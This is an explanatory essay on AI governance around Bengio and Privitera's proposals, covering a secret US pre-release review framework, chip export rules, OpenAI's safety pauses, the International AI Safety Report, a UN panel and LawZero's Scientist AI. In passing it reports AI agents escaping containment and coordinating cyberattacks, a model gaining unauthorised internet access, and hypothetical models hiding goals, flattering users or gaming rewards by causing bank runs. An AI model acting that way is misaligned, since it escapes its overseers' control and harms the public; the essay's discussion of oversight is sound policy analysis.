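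The administration completed its seven-page framework around 1 August and didn't publish it. People familiar with the text told Ramkumar (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026) that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that companies and officials might disagree about which models those were. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents in September. It wanted to know which companies take part and what the framework's legal basis is, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

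In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, as he had argued at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner works for a progressive think tank, but he and the libertarians at Cato largely agree. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries about what a president could do with the same power in secret. For example, a president could name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the best models before an election, and leave out the other's.

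State control of this kind may well improve safety. Government testers see a dangerous model before criminals do, and a company that knows this has a reason to be careful. But it doesn't meet Bengio and Privitera's standard. They asked for binding law, and the United States has a voluntary arrangement that companies are afraid to refuse. They also asked for democratic oversight. Voters elected the president and can vote for someone else, but they can't judge a decision when they don't know what rule it followed.

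Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, companies could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But this doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, who decides, how a company can appeal or what law authorizes the framework. Conner wants Congress to pass a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. This would be much closer to the roadmap and would keep the tests classified.

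### Chips and diplomacy

The United States has also moved towards tracking compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a gap that Shavit's directory of owners would also have to address, because a company can rent chips in another country without owning any. But the rule is meant to hold back a rival, whereas under Shavit's scheme countries could verify each other's training runs, which matters because a country will accept inspections more readily if it can inspect the other side too.

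Axios (September 2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed that month on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The op-ed's minimal global rules would need a written text and a way to check that both sides follow it.

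### Pauses

Bengio and Privitera accept that a temporary pause in AI development might become necessary. Their other policies would make a pause more practical, because a government needs to know where the chips are to enforce it and needs test results to judge when to begin and end it.

No government had ordered a general pause by December 2026, but OpenAI had paused some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,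 WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons and survive, but they were short, and OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Bengio asked for a similar system in 2023, but he wanted the regulator to control it.

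## The research proposal and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and Privitera's second goal, research on trustworthy AI, has three parts. They want scientists to map all the risks of AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the evidence on global warming. They want a funded research agenda for each risk. They also want researchers to build *defensive AI*, safe systems that could protect people against misused or uncontrolled ones. Of the three parts, the mapping of risks has progressed the most.

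### How the Report came about

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair that same month, according to TIME. He and Privitera had asked for something similar in their op-ed just before the summit, and both then helped to run the review. The timing alone doesn't show that the op-ed influenced anyone at the summit, since the idea was already circulating. In a 2023 paper on international institutions, Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, had outlined a commission to build expert consensus on advanced AI.

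Bengio's team published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* in May 2024, for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, with Privitera as lead writer and contributions from 96 experts. The second edition came out in February 2026, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Privitera advised Bengio from February to July 2025, while the team planned that edition, and then became a consultant to it.

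A yearly report soon proved too slow. OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the first edition was finished on 5 December 2024 but before it was published. In a late note to readers, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. In October 2025 he wrote on the social network Bluesky that AI was changing too quickly for an annual report, and introduced the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), a short supplement on new capabilities and their risks. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November.

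### Evidence without recommendations

The op-ed is a list of policies, whereas the Report recommends none. The Report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work, and leaves the decisions to governments.

Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty facing those governments an *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

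An example with invented numbers shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent an accident costing $50 billion. If the accident has a 5% chance of happening in any year, a year's delay costs $2.5 billion on average, so the government should act. If the chance is 1%, the average cost is only $500 million, so the government should wait. But the evidence needed to distinguish 1% from 5% may come only after the accident.

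Bengio and Privitera chose to act early, asking for binding rules and mandatory testing in 2023, when much of the evidence was still missing. Their research goal partly addresses the dilemma between acting early and waiting for evidence, because good research produces evidence sooner. The Report can't justify their choice, though, because it warns against both acting too early and delaying. Opponents and supporters of regulation can quote it equally fairly.

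### What the map leaves out

Bengio and Privitera asked for a map of all AI risks. The Report has always been narrower, covering only general-purpose AI. It excludes, for example, face-recognition cameras and programs that only rank job applicants. The first edition covered 13 kinds of risk, and the second covers eight.

| Kind of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
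| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

Bengio explains in his foreword that, after long consultation, the team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought a rigorous review would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and he wanted to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. These reasons are sensible, but the edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which make up much of what researchers on existing harms feared the Bletchley process would neglect.

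Concentration of power, the op-ed's main democratic worry, has also become less prominent in the reports. The 2025 edition, like the interim report, has a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The main danger it describes is that banks and other essential services come to depend on the same few models, so that one flaw can disrupt them all at once. This is quite different from Bengio's fear of a handful of people controlling superhuman AI. The 2026 edition has no section on concentration, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions concentration of power in his foreword as one of the wider impacts the report reviews.

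### Governments and critics

The Report also differs from the IPCC in who controls the text. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to soften the wording, but they can't easily disown what their delegates approved. For the Report, governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the British government, which started the process, had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

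This independence can lose the report a government's support, as happened with the United States in 2026. American officials commented on earlier drafts of the second edition, but the government declined to support the final version, as Bengio confirmed at the launch. A year earlier, the United States had supplied a member of the advisory panel, Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. According to Bengio's website, 29 countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, down from 30 the year before.

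It isn't clear whether the Americans disliked the contents or simply didn't want to endorse an international project, though the second looks more likely. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the United States had opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have held up the text instead of declining to endorse it.

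The Report's contributors hold more varied views than the reputation of its chair, Bengio, might suggest. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, don't share his view of catastrophic risk, but they contributed to both editions, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the Report as the work of one camp, though it doesn't mean they endorse every finding. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", about capabilities, risks and remedies.

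### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and come from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. In July 2026 the Panel (2026) issued a preliminary report that covers much of what the International AI Safety Report had dropped, including environmental damage, privacy and discrimination. It also adds human rights and child safety.

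The panel also addresses the concentration of power. According to the panel, the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The panel warns that such concentration could "enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", which is close to the op-ed's concern. It also distinguishes access to AI from the ability to influence how AI develops. A country that only rents foreign models can gain access to AI while losing control over the standards built into them. The panel notes that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

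Together, the Report and the UN panel come closer to the map in the op-ed than either does alone. One large gap is military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the panel's mandate. Agreement between the Report and the panel is also less independent than it seems, because they share a chair and the panel often cites the Report and has adopted its concept of the evidence dilemma.

Like the Report, the panel doesn't recommend policies. Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise its work and "pollute" the science, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The next annual report is due in time for a UN conference in New York in May 2027.

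Progress on the funded research agendas is harder to find. The panel lists questions that scientists can't yet answer, such as how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic and whether existing governance measures work. The list is a good start for a research agenda, but it comes with no budget. In 2023 Bengio asked for a third of AI research budgets, but by October 2026 he was complaining that safety research had lost priority.

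### Defensive AI

Bengio and Privitera attached three conditions to their proposal because an AI strong enough to stop dangerous AIs would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers must build defensive AI securely, because a thief who stole it would gain a weapon and learn how to get around the defence. The defence must have no single point of failure, because everyone who relied on one system would be exposed if it broke down or turned against them. It must also be under democratic governance, because whoever controls the strongest defence may also be able to attack everyone else.

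The network of non-profit laboratories that Bengio proposed to the US Senate forum suits the last two conditions better than the first, because each additional laboratory is another place from which someone could steal the model. A network therefore protects against failure and abuse but is less secure, unless all its members can guard their systems equally well.

Nobody has built that network. In June 2025 Bengio founded one laboratory, LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million in September 2026. Funding from two democracies brings LawZero closer to public control than a company with shareholders would be, but it doesn't by itself give the public a say in what the laboratory builds or who may use it.

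### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's project is called *Scientist AI*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that companies train today's assistants to please their users, so the training shapes a model around the effects of its answers. This leads to flattery, and LawZero fears it will also lead to a system that pursues goals no designer intended and is able to hide them.

The central part of Scientist AI is a *Predictor*, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. This probability is meant to match the one a Bayesian system would give after weighing every explanation against the evidence.

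Suppose an AI agent tries to install a software patch, and 100 out of 1,000 such patches are malicious. This patch sends data to an unknown address, as do 80 of the malicious patches and 18 of the harmless ones. The probability that it is malicious is then 80 out of 98, or about 82%. If the operator has set the limit at 1%, a program between the agent and the outside world blocks the installation. The real Predictor would have to make such estimates without such clear counts.

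Two features of the training are supposed to keep the Predictor honest, one of which LawZero calls contextualization. Human writing is full of errors, boasts and lies, and a model that learns to imitate it may pick up the motives behind them. LawZero therefore separates "someone claimed that this bridge is safe" from "this bridge is safe", so that the Predictor can learn that people make a claim without treating it as a fact.

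The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that training gives the Predictor no feedback about the effects of its predictions. Suppose a system forecasts bank failures, publishes its forecasts and is rewarded whenever one comes true. It could learn that a confident prediction of failure starts a run on the bank, which makes the prediction come true. If training rewards the system only for accounting well for evidence that its forecast could not have affected, causing a run does not increase its reward.

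In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and researchers from LawZero and several universities argue formally that such a Predictor could forecast how agents behave without becoming an agent itself. For instance, a good Predictor must be able to model a liar, but it can do so without lying. The researchers also argue that the constraints that make it accurate penalize coordinated deception. This is plausible because a false answer about one event has to fit the answers about everything connected with it, and each distortion makes the Predictor less accurate.

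This argument is the main result so far, and it applies to a Predictor that training has brought close to the Bayesian ideal. Developers still have to show that they can train a large model to be that close. The approximation could be worst in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail is most needed. Even a good guardrail could be a nuisance. If a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly stops one in a thousand, somebody has to deal with 1,000 false alarms daily.

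The researchers also acknowledge that their guarantees cover only goals arising inside the Predictor and don't prevent anyone from using it as part of an agent. A criminal could ask it which of 500 plans was most likely to succeed, then carry out that plan. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that includes independent checks and operational controls. Those controls would also have to govern access to the Predictor, so democratic governance remains necessary even if the theory is right.

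LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Jonathan Barry wrote the article as an insider, having worked on the Report's secretariat at Mila, where LawZero began. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio hopes developers will later build more capable systems on the same foundation. He has to compete with companies that focus mostly on agents because, he said, "that's where they can make the fast buck".

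### Bengio as chair and as campaigner

Bengio now leads two scientific reviews that make no recommendations, though he makes many in his own name. The Report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views. Similarly, his campaigns don't have the backing of the hundred or so experts who worked on the Report.

In August 2024, between the interim report and the first full edition, Bengio applied the 2023 op-ed's case for binding law to a particular bill, defending California's SB 1047 in Fortune (2024). He pointed out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". In October 2025, a week after the first update, he promoted a public statement on superintelligence and wrote that the public must have "a much stronger say" in where AI goes. In September 2026, he still wanted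 treaties and democratic safeguards, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

Bengio's tone changed that autumn, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment and coordinated cyberattacks. In an open letter on 8 October, published by the newsletter Transformer as *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that an American company must reach self-improving AI before China does, because he thought neither country was ready to build it safely.

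Bengio also wrote that he no longer expected sufficient government regulation in time. This is a large departure from the op-ed, where most of the remedies depend on governments. In February, when he launched the Report's second edition, he told Transformer that the next step was up to policymakers. By October he was asking individual employees to act without waiting for them.

The obvious objection to Bengio's appeal is that the companies would go on building the same models with fewer cautious people on staff. He concedes part of this, acknowledging that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. His argument is strongest for employees who have tried and failed to slow a dangerous project, and weakest for those who can still stop one. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he wrote that LawZero was short of time and of "people like you".
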